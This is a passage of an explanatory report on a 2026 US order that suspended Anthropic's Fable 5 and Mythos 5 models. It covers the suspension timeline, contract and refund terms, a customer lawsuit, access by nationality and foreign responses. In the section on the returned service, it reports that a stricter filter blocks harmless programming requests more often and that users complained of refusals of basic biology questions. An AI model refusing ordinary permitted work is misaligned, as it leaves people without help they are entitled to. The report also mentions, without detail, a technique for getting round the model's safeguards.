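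| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Open to invited organisations |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Cleared for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back for customers who buy from Anthropic | Back |

Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for nearly 19 days. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited longer, because Anthropic restored its own platforms first. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the cloud platforms followed soon afterwards but does not give a date. The Cape Town bank, which buys through AWS, would have been among the last to get the model back.

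Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove reports. In return for the licence requirement ending, Anthropic made several commitments, which it lists in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- designated government partners can test important new models and their safeguards before release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them;
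- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards, and share the fixes so that officials can test them;
- it will give the government its reports on misuse before publishing them;
- it will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

The first two resemble an audit right and a notification right, but they are public commitments rather than contract clauses, so a court could not readily enforce them. They go well beyond anything in Anthropic's standard terms. The US government could offer to lift its own order in exchange. A foreign bank that asked to examine a new model's safeguards before release, with Anthropic's engineers present, would have nothing comparable to offer.

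### The service that came back

Fable 5 returned under the same name with a stricter filter, which Anthropic had trained with the government to stop the reported technique. The filter blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. Those requests then go to Opus 4.8.

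Within days, some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Such complaints are weak evidence of a general decline, since people who notice no change seldom post. But Anthropic's admission about programming shows that the service had changed. A software company in Nairobi that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have had to test it again on 1 July and check how often its answers came from Opus 4.8.

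Prices also changed, although the order did not require this. Anthropic first allowed subscribers to spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to pay for each use. Subscribers objected and Anthropic postponed the change, eventually to 19 July. Since then the more expensive plans have included Fable models, while users on Pro plans and standard Team seats pay for each use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Businesses that connect through the API already paid this way.

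### Refunds and the suspension clause

Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded to a Pro, Max or Team plan between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reported the offer, citing Forbes, but could not confirm the dates with Anthropic. If the refund was calculated by the day, someone who bought a $20 monthly plan on 9 June and cancelled on 20 June would have received about $13. To get the refund, customers had to give up the whole plan, including the models that still worked.

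Subscribers in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom had a second option. Under Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, they may receive a refund, reduced according to use, if they ask within 14 days of purchase. A London subscriber who upgraded on 9 June could have requested one until 23 June without mentioning the suspension, while a subscriber in Nairobi had to rely on the temporary offer.

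In July Anthropic gave some subscribers free credits to ease the move to paying by use, according to its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. The credits were not compensation for the weeks in June.

None of this covered a business's wider losses, and under clause I.3 of the Commercial Terms Anthropic owes nothing for a suspension required by law. Anthropic posted a notice the same day and restored the models in under three weeks, so a claim that it had not made reasonable efforts to notify customers or restore access would be weak. Its promise not to retire Fable 5 before June 2027 would not help customers either, because the model was suspended, not retired.

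An American customer with only American staff would have had a slightly better argument than a foreign one. The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve that customer, so the legal prohibition did not strictly apply. Anthropic could answer that it had no way to obey the order and still serve Americans. It might also cite the ground covering a material increase in cost, since building a nationality check for every user would be expensive. The customer would still have to overcome the exclusion of liability to recover anything.

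Anthropic's terms are not unusual in this respect. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) observes that most agreements with AI providers contain broad rights to suspend service to comply with regulation. The law firm advises customers to check what remedy, if any, they have when access ends for reasons outside their control. A negotiated contract could at least refund prepaid fees for the period without access, release the customer from any minimum spend and allow the customer to terminate immediately. A provider would find these terms easier to accept than paying for a customer's lost business, because it would be returning money for a service it did not supply.

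### The customer that sued

One customer went to court, but it sued the US government, not Anthropic. Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, makes software that drafts documents for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

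MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, the economic emergencies law and the law governing agency decision-making. It also argued that the model and its answers might be "informational materials", which the emergencies law protects from some controls.

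The complaint's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm is hard to accept at face value, because Legion had been running its business before Fable 5 existed and its Canadian developers could still use Anthropic's older models. A lesser harm is plausible, since a young company may lose customers if its rivals get better tools first, but the order had also cut those rivals off from Fable 5.

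The court never had to consider this. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The government lifted the controls only a week after Legion sued. The suit may have added a little pressure, but Anthropic's negotiations had begun well before it and had already restored access to Mythos 5 for some users.

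No customer is publicly known to have won damages from Anthropic over the suspension or persuaded a regulator to order compensation. Small claims may exist, since arbitrations can stay private, but there are unlikely to be many because the standard terms give customers so little to claim.

| | Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Nayara Energy, 2025 | The court's prosecutor, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
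|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the order | US sanctions on the bank and its owner | EU sanctions on the company | US sanctions on one official | A US licence requirement sent to the provider |
| Warning | Sanctions took effect at once | None, according to Nayara | Microsoft and the court were in contact for months | None for customers |
| Contract | Not public | Not public; Nayara had paid in advance | Not public | Allowed suspension without liability |
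| Court or regulator | A US licence allowed suppliers to deal with trustees | Microsoft restored service after Nayara sued | No public ruling | The customer dropped its suit |
| Time without service | The bank never reopened | 8 days | No return announced | Nearly 19 days, longer through cloud platforms |

Nayara's is the only one of the four cases in which a customer's lawsuit seems to have restored the service. It is also the only one in which the supplier's home government had not ordered the cut-off, so an Indian court could plausibly have told Microsoft to resume service without requiring it to break American law, but the same court could have done little for an Indian customer of Fable 5 in June 2026.

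### Access by nationality

When the government began to relax the order, it restored access for Americans first. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month, according to Wingrove and Metz.

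The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. The first order did not exempt Britain, although it is a close US ally and has one of the best-equipped testing bodies in the world. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for Glasswing's other domestic and international partners, so the government still had influence over who received Mythos after the licence requirement was removed.

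Banks outside the United States had a particular reason to want the model, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair its systems before criminals attack them. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* reports that European banks spent weeks asking for access before the US government intervened on national security grounds. JPMorgan Chase had access, but Payment Expert understood that no European institution did.

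Anthropic agreed instead to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system and is chaired by Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey. Banks can learn from a briefing which kinds of weakness to look for, but a briefing doesn't test a particular bank's payment software, and a small bank may lack the engineers to turn general advice into repairs. A foreign bank faces the same attackers as JPMorgan Chase, so being left out harms it more than losing a convenient tool would.

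OpenAI offered European banks its GPT-5.5 model, which Payment Expert describes as a close replacement. But the US government could influence OpenAI too. On 26 June, OpenAI released a preview of its next model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners that the government had approved. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that all of these partners were in the United States. OpenAI called this a short-term step and released the model more widely in July.

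A delayed release breaks no contract, because customers have no right to a model that the provider has not yet sold them. Audit, notification and exit rights would not have helped a Kenyan bank get GPT-5.6 sooner. A delay of a few weeks does far less harm than losing a model already in use. If such delays grew longer, though, foreign customers could fall steadily behind American competitors even if their service was never suspended.

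### How governments and banks responded

The White House defended its policy as balancing innovation and security. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, said the security concerns affected both the United States and its allies, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Critics replied that the order amounted to a licensing system, less than two weeks after an executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing for AI models.

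Two days after the shutdown, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed such situations on overreliance on certain models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option. Earlier in June, the European Union had launched a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and the Fable order strengthened that policy. In India, the order led to calls for domestic models and computing power. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026) referred to a report that the country had backed 12 AI projects after the ban. The British government had already announced a £500 million fund for domestic AI, according to Mishcon de Reya, but no British model then matched Fable 5.

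These governments can all pay for at least part of an alternative, which many smaller ones can't. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that open-weight Chinese models could be an attractive backup for some uses. He also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Foreign customers may therefore leave for other models without putting much pressure on Washington.

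Businesses had known of the risk in principle but had done little about it. Marc Warner, the chief technology officer of Accenture, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a US cut-off seriously. Birchall also cites a survey by CUDO Compute in which 46 percent of UK organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market. CUDO sells cloud computing services, so it has an interest in that figure, but even in its survey 43 percent said that cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty.

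*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, an article on Risk.net, reports that the restrictions were pushing foreign banks to use more providers, and that some European regulators had privately raised concerns about concentration. Rising costs were also pushing banks to use more providers, so not every new contract is a response to the order. A supervisor's private concern is weaker than a rule, but a bank that wants an easy inspection may still act on it.

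A second provider, even an American one, would have worked well as a backup in June 2026 because the order covered only two models from one company. A bank that had already tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could have switched to it that night. That backup would not have helped against a general rule on advanced models, and the research firm Gartner warned in the week after the shutdown that governments would probably intervene again.

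The uncertainty comes partly from the government's use of a private letter, which gives customers nothing to watch for beforehand. A published rule that set technical limits would let customers see which models were at risk, and Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for how serious a failure of a model's safeguards is. It would score each failure on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find.

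If governments agreed to intervene only above a certain score, a narrow fault would be less likely to shut down a hospital's assistant overnight. The US government has made no such promise. The scale also doesn't measure how a shutdown would harm the people who depend on the model, so a foreign hospital would still need someone to argue its case to the US government.
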